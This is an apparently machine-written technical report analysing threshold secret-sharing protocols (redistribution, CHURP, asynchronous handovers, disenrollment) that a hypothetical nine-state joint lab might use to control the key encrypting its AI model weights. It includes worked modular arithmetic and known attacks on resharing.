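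Redistribution does better because giving up an old share and receiving a new one are separate roles, so a departing state sees no point on the new polynomial and a newcomer sees none on the old one. Wong and colleagues prove that k−1 old shares and k−1 new shares do not determine the key. With a threshold of six on both lists, the two polynomials have eleven unknowns: the key they share and five other coefficients each. Five stolen shares from each list give only ten equations (own arithmetic), so the attacker cannot rule out any key, as with ten shares stolen around a refresh. The six conspirators in the joint lab hold exactly these ten shares, five old and five new.

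This theorem covers the final shares but not the messages that corrupt members see during the handover. A short argument, which is my own and not a published proof, suggests that these messages don't help an attacker either, provided that all states follow the protocol and nobody can read the others' private messages. In the worst case, the attacker controls five of the six old states that carry out the handover and needs the weighted share of the sixth. The sixth state hides this share as the constant term of a random polynomial of degree five. The attacker's five members on the new list receive only five points on that polynomial, which fit every possible constant term.

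A state that stays on the list uses its old share in the handover and receives a new one. If it does both on one machine, an attacker inside that machine during the handover sees both shares, and the state counts as compromised on both the old and new lists. The state can avoid this by receiving its new share on a clean machine, in a different office if necessary.

### How CHURP hands over a key

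Plain redistribution therefore withstands this attacker as long as the corrupt members only spy. CHURP (churn-robust proactivization) is also proven secure against members of either list who cheat. It raises the threshold only during the handover, so even 2(k−1) corrupt members have too few shares.

It does this with a two-variable polynomial, B(x, y), where B(0, 0) is the key. The degree is k−1 in x and 2(k−1) in y. A toy example with three holders and a threshold of two is B(x, y) = 7 + 3x + 4y + 2xy + 5y² + xy², again modulo 31. All the arithmetic is this report's own. The table gives the polynomial's values, with a row for each x and a column for each y.

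| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 22 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| x = 2 | 28 | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 6 | 25 | 16 |
| x = 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 7 (the key) |

The values in each row lie on a parabola, and those in each column lie on a straight line. A holder who knows three values in its row can calculate the fourth, at y = 0. These fourth values, 10, 13 and 16, also lie on a straight line, so any two holders can find the key: 2·10 − 13 = 7. If the holders had columns instead, each could calculate its value at x = 0. Those values, 16, 4 and 2, lie on a parabola, so it would take all three holders to find the key: 3·16 − 3·4 + 2 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31.

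CHURP calls a row a full share and a column a reduced share. Holders keep full shares in normal use and switch to reduced shares for the handover. Suppose the third holder leaves and a newcomer takes its place:

1. **Share reduction.** Each remaining old holder sends every new holder the value where its own row crosses that holder's column. The newcomer receives 20 and 7, which determine the line 2 + 18x, its column. The new list now holds columns, and the threshold has risen from two to three.
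2. **Randomisation.** The new holders jointly create a random two-variable polynomial that is zero at (0, 0) and add it to B. They start as in a 1995 refresh, with random polynomials that have no constant term. Suppose these add up to 3y + y², which gives the holders 4, 10 and 18. Each holder then picks a random line starting at its number, say 4 + 6x, 10 + x and 18 + 9x, and adds it to its column. The columns become 20 + 12x, 14 + 12x and 20 + 27x.
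3. **Return to full shares.** Each new holder sends the others the values where its column crosses their rows, and everyone works out a new row. The values at y = 0 are now 3, 30 and 26. Any two of them again give the key, for instance 2·3 − 30 = −24, which is 7 modulo 31.

Once this is complete, the old holders delete their rows and the new holders delete their columns. Combining an old row with a new one does not recover the key. For example, the old value 10 and the new value 30 give 2·10 − 30 = −10, which is 21 modulo 31, not the key.

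Suppose an attacker controls the first holder on the old list and the newcomer on the new one. If the newcomer had received the departing holder's row, the attacker would have two rows, which are enough to compute the key. In CHURP, the attacker instead has one row and one column during the handover. These give four independent equations for the six coefficients of B, and every possible key is consistent with them.

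In their secrecy proof, Maram and colleagues show this for groups of any size. They assume the attacker has k−1 full shares and 2(k−1) reduced shares, because it may have kept k−1 reduced shares from the previous handover. Together, these shares give no information about the key. The randomisation makes the new full shares independent of the old ones as long as at least one participant is honest. The same reasoning applies to each later handover.

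The holders check one another's messages against commitments, as in the 1995 protocol. CHURP normally uses a compact type of commitment that depends on a trusted set-up. Anyone who knows the secret number behind the set-up can pass off false values as genuine, so its creators must destroy it. If a group runs the set-up jointly, only one member needs to be honest. CHURP also includes a test that detects a failure of these commitments and a slower fallback that does not use them. The fallback tolerates corruption of fewer than a third of the holders, compared with fewer than half in the normal procedure. If any member misbehaves during the normal procedure, the holders switch to a slower version of it that can identify the culprit.

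Changing the threshold is more awkward than in plain redistribution. To raise it, the new holders randomise with a polynomial of higher degree. To lower it, the old holders create two imaginary members for each step down and publish those members' shares for everyone to use.

The half-of-n condition in the 1995 theorem also applies to CHURP and rules out the joint lab's six-of-nine threshold. With a threshold of five, the temporary threshold is nine, so recovering the key takes reduced shares from every member on the list. With a threshold of six, the temporary threshold would be eleven (own arithmetic), more than the nine members on the list.

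### What a handover costs

Maram and colleagues timed CHURP's normal procedure on up to about a thousand rented cloud machines and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. With about 100 holders, a handover took 2.92 seconds with all the machines in one region and 4.54 seconds with them spread across North America, Asia and Europe. With 1,001 holders in one region, it took about three minutes. The list of holders stayed the same in every run, and a trusted machine replaced the blockchain on which CHURP publishes its messages. The times therefore include computation and private messages, but not the delay of a real blockchain or the admission of new members.

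Maram and colleagues compared CHURP with MPSS (mobile proactive secret sharing), an earlier protocol by Schultz and colleagues that can also hand a key to a new list. MPSS hides the shares in transit behind extra random polynomials, as the 1995 protocol does when it restores a lost share. Each old holder sends everyone a proposal whose size grows with the square of the number of holders, so the total data sent grows with the fourth power. For about 100 holders, CHURP's normal procedure sent 2.3 megabytes and MPSS sent about 5.3 gigabytes, roughly 2,300 times as much. Maram and colleagues wrote both programs themselves, and both figures are for the case where nobody cheats.

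That difference matters for a blockchain with hundreds of anonymous participants but is negligible for nine governments. CHURP's traffic grows with n² if everyone behaves and with n³ if somebody cheats. For nine states, n² is 81, n³ is 729 and even n⁴ is only 6,561. By the formulas in the CHURP paper, a handover among nine holders would take about 21 kilobytes of traffic with CHURP and about 350 kilobytes with MPSS (own arithmetic), and a diplomatic mission could carry either amount on a memory stick.

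A lab would do better to choose a scheme by its guarantees. MPSS tolerates late messages, but it requires k−1 to be less than a third of n, so nine states could have a threshold of at most three (own arithmetic). Any three governments could then open the weights. CHURP allows a threshold of up to five and protects against dishonest members on both the old and new lists. If the founders insist on six, plain redistribution is the natural choice of the three. It works with any threshold and, under the condition given by Nikov and colleagues, tolerates cheating by some of the old holders, but its guarantee against dishonest newcomers is weaker.

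### Recent designs

Engineers have begun to build CHURP into larger systems. The key-manager machines of Oasis, a blockchain platform, currently all hold the same master secrets, so breaking into one could expose past secrets. Oasis' design document *ADR 0023* (2025) proposes giving each machine only a share. Its status is "Proposed", so it is not evidence of live use.

The proposal adds administrative steps that a joint lab would also need. Machines that want to be on the next list apply one epoch in advance. Each publishes a fingerprint of the commitments to its random polynomial, so that it cannot change the polynomial after seeing what the others do. After the handover, each applicant confirms that it has received its share by publishing a fingerprint of the combined commitments. The new list takes over only when every applicant has published the same fingerprint, and the old holders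 then delete their shares. If the list has not changed, the machines carry out only the randomisation.

A policy signed by the owner of the key manager determines which software may join. In a joint lab, the states would have to agree on who signs the policy, because the cryptography would transfer the key to whatever list of members was supplied. Oasis also lets the owner later change the policy, the time between handovers and the number of lost shares the group can tolerate, but not the threshold. A lab with a two-thirds rule could not use the design unchanged, because its threshold would have to change with the number of members.

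*Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, 2025) combines CHURP with FROST, a method by which a group signs messages jointly. The combined protocol can change both the signers and the threshold while keeping the group's public key the same. Making a new key for every new list would burden everyone who relies on the old one. The owner of a shared cryptocurrency wallet would have to move the money, and every participant in a blockchain run by a fixed group of validators would have to update its software. A joint lab would have a similar reason to keep its key, since it locks the file keys of all its models with that key.

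FROST uses ordinary Shamir shares, so Cimatti and colleagues add a single conversion step in which the holders extend their shares into a two-variable polynomial. The holders can then run CHURP at the start of each epoch and sign as usual in between. A lab that began with Shamir shares could switch to CHURP in the same way if its threshold were low enough. Cimatti and colleagues considered combining separate techniques instead, such as computing an extra share for a newcomer or publishing a share to lower the threshold. They point out that the security of such a combination is hard to assess, and the attack on the newcomer's extra share supports their concern.

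PIVOT, the August 2026 preprint by Sharma and Srivastava, uses plain redistribution with weighted shares. Each old server must prove that the constant term of its new polynomial comes from the share certified for the current epoch, which closes the gap that Wong and colleagues found. If a server fails to prove this, the others can identify it and restart with a different group. As an application, Sharma and Srivastava describe an encrypted database that stays readable under the same key when the servers holding the shares change.

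## Completing a handover when members refuse or dispute it

A state that its partners want to suspend is unlikely to help them do it. It can stay silent during the handover, send false numbers, or declare the vote against it invalid and urge its allies not to take part. Redistribution does not need the suspended state, since any six of the nine old states can pass the key to a new list of states. But if three of the other eight side with it, only five are left, one too few for the handover (own arithmetic).

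Any four states can already stop the lab from opening the weights, but blocking a handover has a different effect. When the handover fails, the old shares stay valid and the suspended state remains one of the nine holders whose consent counts, so that state benefits from a stalemate.

### Secrecy and completion

A handover protocol can guarantee secrecy, which means that hostile members learn nothing about the key. It can also guarantee completion, which means that the honest members of the new list end up with correct shares of the same key, whatever the hostile members do. Maram and colleagues, who call completion "integrity", prove both properties for CHURP against an attacker who controls up to k−1 members of each list.

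The choice of threshold pulls the two apart. With a threshold of k, k−1 states can pool their shares and learn nothing, and n−k states can refuse without stopping the rest. These two numbers always add up to n−1, which is eight for the nine states (own arithmetic):

| Threshold | States that can pool shares and learn nothing | Refusals that the others can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 2 | 6 |
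| 4 of 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 6 | 2 |

Raising the threshold by one protects the key against one more spy, but it also reduces by one the number of objectors needed to block a handover. No protocol can avoid this trade-off, because it follows from the definition of a threshold.

The half-of-n condition assumes that the states that might leak their shares are the same ones that might refuse to take part. At a threshold of five of nine, the scheme tolerates equal numbers of each. The founders have a reason to count the two groups separately and keep the threshold at six, because a government can secretly leak its share for years without consequences, whereas obstructing a treaty body is visible and has diplomatic consequences.

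### CHURP's conditions with nine states

CHURP counts the same states both ways. Its first condition, that hostile members make up less than half of each list, limits nine states to a threshold of five.

The second condition is that at least 2k−1 of the old members are present. Each new holder needs k correct numbers from the old members, and up to k−1 of those present may send wrong numbers or none. With a threshold of five, all nine states must be present. The highest threshold with guaranteed completion is four if one or two states are absent, and three if three are absent (own arithmetic).

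An absent state here means one that is missing in addition to the k−1 hostile ones. A lab that suspends a single state can count it as one of the four hostile states. A threshold of five then still works on the old list, because the five honest states supply the five numbers that each new holder needs. If four states are hostile and an honest one also loses its connection, the remaining honest states can supply only four of those numbers.

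The new membership list causes a problem even when every remaining member takes part. If the lab suspends a state and does not replace it, eight members remain, and fewer than half of eight means at most three. CHURP's guarantee then covers a threshold of at most four of eight, while the two-thirds rule would require six (own arithmetic). Each suspension would make it easier for the remaining governments to open the weights.

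CHURP's normal procedure also lets a member sabotage the first attempt at a handover without being identified. It detects false data but cannot establish who sent it, because the members exchange the data privately and a recipient cannot prove to the others what it received. The members then switch to the slower procedure, in which they publish every message with a proof of correctness and can expel anyone who cheats. They do not go back to find out who sent the false data, so a state could sabotage the first attempt, follow the rules in the second and leave no evidence. Nine governments exchange so little data that they would lose almost nothing by using the slower procedure from the start.

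Delaying a private message only forces the same switch to the slower procedure, and an attacker who causes the delay cannot learn or change the key. The slower procedure needs a public record on which every posted message appears within a known time. The old members can keep using the key in the meantime, so a disputed handover need not shut down the lab.

### Higher thresholds and weaker promises

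The founders may prefer to keep the six-of-nine threshold and accept a weaker guarantee that a handover will finish. Dolev and colleagues published the first refresh protocol that keeps a key secret when most holders are corrupt. It treats leaking, cheating and failure as separate problems. If up to e honest holders may fail and lose their shares, the protocol is secure as long as fewer than n−e holders leak. A six-of-nine threshold has to withstand five leaks, so it can tolerate up to three failures (own arithmetic), as in the table above.

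The guarantee against cheating is weaker. One variant tolerates an attacker who controls a majority of the holders, provided that fewer than n/2−e of them actively cheat. For nine states, this allows up to four cheating states if no honest state fails and up to three if one does (own arithmetic). Dolev and colleagues call this variant non-robust, meaning that the key stays secret but the cheating states may be able to stop the refresh. Eldefrawy and colleagues added procedures for members who join or leave, and reduced the traffic by handling many secrets at once.

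Cryptocurrency wallets already use a protocol that does not guarantee completion. GG18, a 2018 method by Gennaro and Goldfeder for signing jointly with shares of a signature key, is designed for a dishonest majority. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) notes that a single member can therefore abort its resharing procedure. Wallet owners may be able to accept that, but a joint lab that gave each member this power could never suspend a member against its will.

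If a handover aborts, the other states can still complete it if they can identify the culprit and start again without it. Plain redistribution with a public list of commitments to the old shares lets them do this, and any six honest states can then finish. With a six-of-nine threshold, up to three states can therefore delay the handover but not prevent it, as long as the others can tell a state that refuses from one that is slow.

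### Handovers without deadlines

The other states need a deadline to exclude a silent one. A government that misses it can say that a cable failed or that its opponents blocked its messages, and it may be telling the truth. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues point out in *Long Live The Honey Badger* (2023) that protocols with deadlines have to eject a member after a temporary outage. The ejected member counts as one of the failures that the group can tolerate, so an attacker who cuts off an honest member leaves the group able to tolerate fewer failures in the next attempt.

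Asynchronous protocols set no time limit on messages. The members carry on once enough messages have arrived, however long that takes. These protocols work only if fewer than a third of the members are hostile. Suppose f of the n members are hostile. The others can wait for only n−f messages, since the hostile members may never send theirs. But the f missing messages may belong to honest members with slow connections, in which case f of the messages that arrived came from hostile members. The n−2f honest messages must outnumber the f hostile ones, so n must be larger than 3f. Nine states can therefore tolerate at most two hostile members (own arithmetic).

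Yurek and colleagues build on redistribution. With the lab's threshold of six, their handover would work as follows:

1. Each old state splits its share among the members of the new list. It broadcasts all their numbers in encrypted form, with commitments and with proofs that each encrypted number matches its commitment.
2. Every new member checks all the proofs, including those for the other members' numbers. It also checks that the old state has split its real share.
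3. Each new member keeps a list of the old states whose broadcasts have passed. Once there are six, it proposes those six to the others.
4. The new members run an agreement protocol to choose one of the proposed sets. A member accepts a set only when all six broadcasts have reached it and passed its own checks.
5. Each new member decrypts its six numbers and computes its new share from them.

There is no accusation stage, because everyone can recognize a bad broadcast and ignore it. The broadcast method also ensures that if one honest member receives a message, all the other honest members eventually will, so none of them can end up without a share, as can happen in protocols that send each number privately.

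With n members, f of them hostile, the threshold can be anything from f+1 to n−f. For nine states with two hostile members, that is three to seven, so six of nine fits. A threshold of six also works for eight members with two hostile, and seven works for ten with three hostile. The upper limit is never below two-thirds of the members (own arithmetic), so the lab could use this protocol through any change of membership. Yurek and colleagues say that a higher threshold also protects against additional members who follow the rules but leak, which at six of nine means three members beyond the two hostile ones. However, their formal definition of secrecy for the handover covers only the f hostile members on each list.

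A handover without deadlines can tolerate one fewer refusal than one with them. If the suspended state and two allies refuse, the other six of the nine states can still finish a plain redistribution with a deadline, but the asynchronous guarantee no longer holds. If a fourth state refuses, neither method can finish.

Yurek and colleagues tested their protocols on a laptop, with all the members running as tasks on a single processor core. In a group of ten, receiving 1,000 shares and passing them on took each member about 7,700 seconds of computation, or 7.7 seconds per key (own arithmetic). When three of the ten crashed at the start, this fell to about 5,700 seconds, probably because the others had fewer messages to check. One type of encryption and its proofs took more than 80% of the time. They did not run the protocol with members who lied. They also estimated the network delay instead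 of measuring it, assuming at most 0.4 seconds per round between distant data centres and fewer than 20 rounds. They treat this delay as negligible for a large batch of keys, but for a single key it could add up to eight seconds (own arithmetic), about as much as the computation. A lab that changes its membership every few years can ignore both the computation time and the network delay.

COBRA, which Vassantlal and colleagues presented in 2022, finishes only during periods when messages arrive reasonably promptly, and it also tolerates fewer than a third of the members being hostile. The members jointly create random polynomials to disguise the shares in transit. If some honest members end up without a share, the others help them restore it through a step much like the one from 1995. According to Yurek and colleagues, ten COBRA servers on a local network refreshed 100,000 shares in 743.8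 seconds, about 7 milliseconds each (own arithmetic). The faster of their own protocols, which has no high-threshold option, took about 24 milliseconds per share for ten members, but it ran on one core, while COBRA's servers used eight threads.

COBRA's speed does not matter for the joint lab because COBRA does not support a threshold above f+1. With nine states, that limits the threshold to three, as with MPSS (own arithmetic).

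The one-third limit also applies to DyCAPS, another protocol that hands a key to a new list of members without deadlines. *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, a survey from October 2026, cites a newer scheme, GoSSamer, whose designers describe it as lightweight and say its traffic grows only in proportion to the number of members.

### Two lists with the same key

All these protocols assume that the honest members already agree on the new membership list. Maram and colleagues do not cover how members are chosen. Yurek and colleagues assume that honest members agree on the sequence of handovers, and say that any process could settle it. In a dispute over a suspension, the states may be unable to agree on the new list.

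States can reuse their old shares after a handover. Six old states can pass the key to a list of eight without state 9, and six can also pass it to a rival list that includes state 9 and leaves out state 1. Both handovers pass every check because both start from real shares and preserve the public key. Shares from the two lists cannot be combined, but six from either list open the weights.

With nine states, any two groups of six share at least three members. At least three states must therefore take part in both handovers, either to deceive the others or because somebody has misled them about which list is valid. At a threshold of five, the two groups need to share only one state. At four, they need not share any, and the lab could split into two camps that each hold the key without any state having taken part in both handovers (own arithmetic). This is another reason to be wary of the low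 thresholds that CHURP requires when a state is absent.

Six states that create a rival list could have decrypted the weights themselves, so in a narrow sense they gain nothing. But they permanently give the rival list the ability to decrypt. If the lab protects each new model with the same public key, the rival list can decrypt every later model whose ciphertext it obtains, without asking the original six again.

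A shared signed record helps the honest states avoid this. It would have one entry per epoch, listing the members, the threshold and the commitments to the shares, and the states would take part only in a handover that matches the entry. Sharma and Srivastava's protocol includes part of this by having the new members sign a certificate for their combined commitments. The record prevents a state or a message relay from sending different governments conflicting information, and stops an honest state from joining two handovers in the same epoch by mistake.

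If an entry needs six signatures, two conflicting entries for the same epoch would require at least three states to sign both, and their signatures would prove it to everyone. Requiring seven signatures would raise that minimum to five, but three refusals could then block an entry (own arithmetic). Six seems the better choice, since four refusals block the handover in any case.

The record does not control the shares themselves. Six states can carry out a second handover without publishing anything, and the cryptography gives the other three no way to detect it. The record also cannot resolve the suspended state's complaint that the vote was invalid. It can prove which governments signed and what they signed, but whether the suspended state should have had a vote depends on the treaty's rules on suspension.

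### When to delete the old shares

The states can repeat every step in a handover except deleting the old shares. If they delete them too early and the new shares turn out to be faulty, they lose the key. But the longer they wait, the longer the suspended state and five others can use the old shares to open the weights.

Aumasson and Shlomovits found a flaw of the first kind in software that people were using to protect money. Taurus' *Attacking threshold wallets* (2020) announced their paper on it that September. In the resharing procedure, each member checked the numbers it received. If all were valid, it overwrote its old share with the new one, and if any was invalid, it stopped and kept the old share. Each rule is sensible for a member acting alone, but a single dishonest member could send valid numbers to some members and invalid ones to the rest, so that some replaced their shares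 while others kept the old ones. In some cases, an outsider who could corrupt selected messages could do the same. Aumasson and Shlomovits called the attack "Forget and Forgive".

Suppose the nine states reshare the key among themselves and state 9 cheats by sending valid numbers to four states and invalid ones to the other four. Counting its own, there are now five new shares and five old ones, which together are not enough to recover the key. The weights are lost even if state 9 regrets cheating. If state 9 wants to blackmail the others, it instead sends valid numbers to five states and invalid ones to three. Those five are then one short of the six new shares they need, and state 9 has the sixth (own arithmetic).

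The developers fixed the flaw by adding a final round of confirmations. Each new member tells all the old and new members that its share is good, and nobody saves a new share until every other new member has confirmed.

This fix depends on every member receiving the same message. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) describes four members with a threshold of three who want to admit a fifth. The newcomer confirms to two of them and reports a failure to the other two. The first two switch to their new shares and delete the old ones, while the other two keep theirs. Neither pair can use the key alone, but the newcomer can supply the third share the first pair needs and demand payment for it. ING, a Dutch bank, had implemented the fix correctly. Kudelski Security traced the problem to the assumption of a reliable broadcast channel, which many real networks do not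 provide.

The flaw nearly returned two years later, when Thesis, a company that maintains its own version of the signature library tss-lib, was repairing an unrelated vulnerability. Thesis used the confirmation round to check an additional proof. Hess (2023), in *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation*, found that this undermined the earlier fix, and Thesis added another confirmation round. Hess concluded that, in general, members need a full agreement protocol to decide whether a resharing has succeeded. Developers therefore know how to fix the 2020 flaw, but a group without reliable broadcast remains exposed to it.

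Requiring every member on the new list to confirm also lets any one of them cancel the handover by staying silent. An ally of the suspended state could do this at no risk to itself. Accepting fewer confirmations may not help. If two of the eight members on the new list may be lying, the old states need all eight confirmations to be sure of six good shares (own arithmetic).

The protocol of Yurek and colleagues offers a solution, because it guarantees that if one honest member succeeds, all the honest members eventually will. Three confirmations would then be enough, since at least one must come from an honest member. This rule is an inference from the paper's guarantees, not something the paper proposes. The states would post their confirmations on the shared record and delete their old shares when the third appears, so that nobody acts on a message that others have not seen.

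The confirmations must cover the threshold as well as the numbers. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes an attack in which one participant uses a polynomial of too high a degree. With a threshold of six, each old state should use a polynomial of degree five and publish six commitments. If one state uses degree nine and publishes ten commitments, every number it sends still passes Feldman's check and the public key stays the same, but recovering the key now takes ten shares, and only nine exist (own arithmetic). In most resharing schemes based on Feldman's method, this can destroy the key for good, and some programs may blame an honest member for the failure. The states can prevent the attack by counting the commitments before they accept anything. Six of the new holders could also decrypt a harmless test message before anyone deletes an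 old share.

A state that is offline during the handover cannot confirm it or delete its old share. *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues) studies refreshes in which some members are offline and catch up later. It makes "unanimous erasure" a formal requirement, so that members do not end up divided between old and new shares. In the joint lab, an absent state could catch up by reading its encrypted numbers from the record, if it still has the key to decrypt them. Until then it keeps its old share, and its partners cannot tell whether it is having technical trouble or waiting to see who wins the dispute.

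## What old shares can still open

A departed state can do nothing with its old share alone. To recover the key, it needs five more shares from the same epoch, which it can get only from states that failed to delete theirs. The danger therefore depends on how many old shares survive from each epoch.

### Counting by epoch

An attacker who collects five shares from each of twenty epochs has a hundred shares but learns nothing about the key, because the argument for ten shares stolen around a refresh extends to all twenty epochs. A sixth share from any one of those epochs would reveal the key (own arithmetic). This assumes that the attacker has only the shares and no recordings of the messages that delivered them.

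*Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) uses the same rule in its definition of security. The definition allows an attacker to receive enough shares over time to recover the secret, as long as the shares it has not deleted are never enough to do so.

With nine shares and a threshold of six, nobody can ever again open an epoch once any four of its shares no longer exist anywhere. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany delete their shares from an epoch, the Five Eyes countries can keep all five of theirs and will always be one short (own arithmetic). Until four shares are gone, anyone who gathers six can still open the epoch, and the number of shares in the wrong hands can rise long after the epoch has ended.

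Shares from an old epoch also keep that epoch's threshold, even if the lab later sets a higher one. If the threshold in any epoch is four of eight, the highest threshold that CHURP's guarantee allows after a suspension, any four shares from that epoch will recover the key in all later years too.

### States that leave together

The table shows what happens when several of the nine states leave at once and keep their shares (our own calculations). The last column shows how many of the remaining states must delete their old shares to close the epoch.

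| States that leave | Shares they still need | States that stay | Can the remaining states use the key alone? | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | Yes | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | No | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | No | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | No | Impossible |

A single departing state's old share is harmless as long as four of the other eight states have deleted theirs. Otherwise, current members could still use it. Suppose five members want to open the weights and cannot find a sixth to agree. If all five kept their shares from before the suspension, they can open the weights with the suspended state's help, because its old share still works with theirs.

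If four or five states leave, neither they nor the remaining states can open the weights alone. A handover also takes six old shares, so the remaining states would need one or two of the leavers to help. It would be better to agree on this before anyone leaves.

Six states that leave together can still open the weights, as they could when they were members. A handover would not prevent this, because it keeps the same key, and the three remaining states could not carry one out anyway. If all six come from the eight founders other than the United States, the United States and its two remaining partners are left with encrypted weights that they cannot decrypt.

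### Departures over many years

Six governments are unlikely to leave on the same day, but they might well leave one at a time. Suppose one founder leaves each year, a new state takes its place, and the lab completes every handover without error. Suppose also that every founder has kept a copy of each share it received.

The first founder to leave takes a share from the first epoch. The second takes one from each of the first two epochs, and so on. After the sixth departure, the former members hold six shares from the first epoch, five from the second, and so on down to one from the sixth (own arithmetic). The six first-epoch shares are enough to recover the key, even if every later handover went well, because each handover kept the same key.

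If the founders instead delete each old share after the handover that replaces it, each leaver has only the share it held on the day it left. Six leavers then have shares from six different epochs, which cannot be combined to recover the key. The danger therefore comes from copies that states keep while they are still members. A state may keep such copies without planning to misuse them. For example, a key office that makes routine backups and never destroys them would have every share its state had held since the first epoch.

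Old shares kept by current members also count. If two current members still have their first-epoch shares in old backups, then after the fourth departure four surviving shares are outside the lab and six survive in total (own arithmetic). The four former members then need only persuade the other two to hand over their shares, or steal them.

The former members do not have to coordinate their departures, or even want the key when they leave. Schultz describes a "lie-in-wait" attack, in which compromised machines behave correctly until the attacker controls enough of them to recover the secret. A former member can wait indefinitely in the same way, because its old share never expires. A foreign intelligence service could also collect the shares from six national archives, which may guard them poorly if everyone believes the shares are obsolete.

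Like a rival list, the six former members could also use their old shares to open every later model locked with the same public key, if they could obtain or steal its ciphertext.

### Why the standard proofs exclude this

The security theorems for refresh and handover do not apply in this scenario because their assumptions no longer hold. The 1995 theorem of Herzberg and colleagues assumes that holders delete their old shares, so in its model an intruder who breaks in during the sixth year cannot find a first-year share.

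Sharma and Srivastava limit the attacker to fewer than k shares from each epoch. Six former members with first-epoch shares exceed that limit, so the theorem does not cover them.

Cojocaru and colleagues confirm that schemes on ordinary computers cannot do without deletion, so even a better proof would have to assume it. In the slow series of departures, if nobody deletes old shares, an attacker can get the key in six epochs by breaking into one state per epoch and copying its first-epoch share. One break-in per epoch is far below any limit in the theorems.

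A state that leaves the lab and keeps its old shares therefore counts as corrupt in every epoch those shares come from, even if it followed the rules at the time. The lab can be within its limit of five corrupt states during an epoch and find years later that the count for that epoch has risen above five.

### Removing members without relying on deletion

An older line of research does not rely on anyone deleting old shares. *Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment* (Blakley, Blakley and colleagues, 1993), a paper from a 1992 conference, studies how to remove a member whose share has become public.

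Once one of the nine shares is public, any five of the other eight states can combine it with theirs to recover the key. This in effect lowers the threshold from six to five, and removing three states this way would lower it to three (own arithmetic). Giving the remaining states new shares of the same key would not help, because their old shares still work with the public one. Blakley and colleagues therefore concluded that keeping the threshold requires a new key.

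*Updating the Parameters of a Threshold Scheme by Minimal Broadcast* (Barwick, Jackson and Martin, 2005) proves that the new key must be completely independent of the old one if any group of members could recover the old key but must not be able to recover the new one. Such a group can compute the old key, so it would also learn anything the old key revealed about the new one. When the lab removes state 9 and keeps the threshold at six, state 9 and any five other states form such a group.

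Barwick and colleagues also identify an exception. The key can stay the same if the threshold falls by one with each removal, for instance from six of nine to five of eight. Every group that could recover the key before a removal still contains enough remaining members to be allowed to recover it afterwards. The joint lab can't use this exception when its first member leaves, because its two-thirds rule keeps the threshold at six.

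In the 1992 model, a trusted dealer gives each member a share over a private channel at the start. After that, the dealer can only make public announcements, because private channels are expensive to set up. Barwick and colleagues give the example of an important key whose holders live in different countries and received their shares by hand, much like the members of a joint lab.

To prepare for L removals, the dealer needs L+1 keys, one for the original group and one for use after each removal. The scheme must then meet two requirements after every removal:

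- Any k remaining members can compute the current key from their shares and the announcements so far.
- Any k−1 remaining members learn nothing about it, even if they also have the shares of everyone the dealer has removed.

Under the main theorem, each member's share must be at least (L+1)m bits long, where m is the length of each key in bits and L is the number of members that can be removed. Nine states with a threshold of six can remove at most three members, since six must remain. With 256-bit keys, each state would need a share of at least 128 bytes (1,024 bits) instead of 32 bytes (own arithmetic), so storage is clearly not the obstacle for a lab of governments.

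Blakley and colleagues describe three schemes that achieve this minimum. The simplest, which they credit to Brickell and Stinson, works as follows for the lab:

1. At the start, the dealer gives each state an ordinary share of the first key and three random numbers, each as long as a key.
2. When a state leaves, the dealer picks a new key and splits it among the remaining states.
3. The dealer adds each new share to one of its recipient's unused random numbers and publishes the sums.
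4. Each remaining state subtracts its random number and obtains its new share. The removed state sees the sums but doesn't know the numbers to subtract.

For the first removal, the dealer publishes eight sums, or 256 bytes (own arithmetic).

### Corrections to the 1992 results

The 1992 paper contained a faulty proof, an incomplete definition and a wrong conjecture. In *Broadcast Enforced Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment*, Li and Poovendran found that the proof of a lemma behind the main theorem fails in its last line, which applies a condition to groups smaller than k even though it holds only for groups of at least k. They supplied a correct proof, so the minimum share size of (L+1)m bits still holds. In *A Note on Threshold Schemes with Disenrollment* (2003), they also gave a shorter argument for this minimum. They treat each share as L+1 independent parts, one for each key. Each part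 must be at least as long as its key, so the share must be at least as long as all the keys combined.

The problem with the definition is more serious for a group whose members distrust one another. The definition allows a scheme in which the dealer splits the key for use after the i-th removal with a threshold of k+i. The shares of the i removed members are public by then and count towards that threshold, so k other members are enough to compute the key. But members can also pool their shares before anyone has left. In the lab, seven founders could compute the key meant for use after the first removal, and all nine could compute every future key (own arithmetic). If the others then removed a founder that had taken part, that founder would already know the replacement key.

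Li and Poovendran therefore added the condition that, until the dealer makes the next announcement, all the shares and earlier announcements together must reveal nothing about the next key. The dealer can meet this condition by hiding each future key behind a random number and publishing that number only when a member is removed. Li and Poovendran acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because members who pooled enough shares in advance can still compute the new key once the number is public. The Brickell-Stinson scheme avoids this problem, since the dealer does not have to choose the later keys or their shares in advance.

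The conjecture by Blakley and colleagues was that the i-th removal needs an announcement at least i times as long as a key. A scheme by Martin, which their paper describes, is a counterexample. When prepared for three removals, it needs announcements of two, one and zero key lengths, while the conjecture requires at least one, two and three (own arithmetic). These figures assume that the removed members' shares are already public. If a departed government keeps its share to itself, the dealer has to publish that share. Li and Poovendran proved that, with the extra condition, every announcement must be at least one key long.

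The 1992 model also removes members one at a time. Li and Poovendran's *Disenrollment with Perfect Forward Secrecy in Threshold Schemes* extends it to let the dealer remove several at once. For nine states with a threshold of six and shares of the minimum size, the shortest possible announcement is 96 bytes for removing one state and 32 bytes for removing three, because removing three leaves fewer states that need new shares (our calculation).

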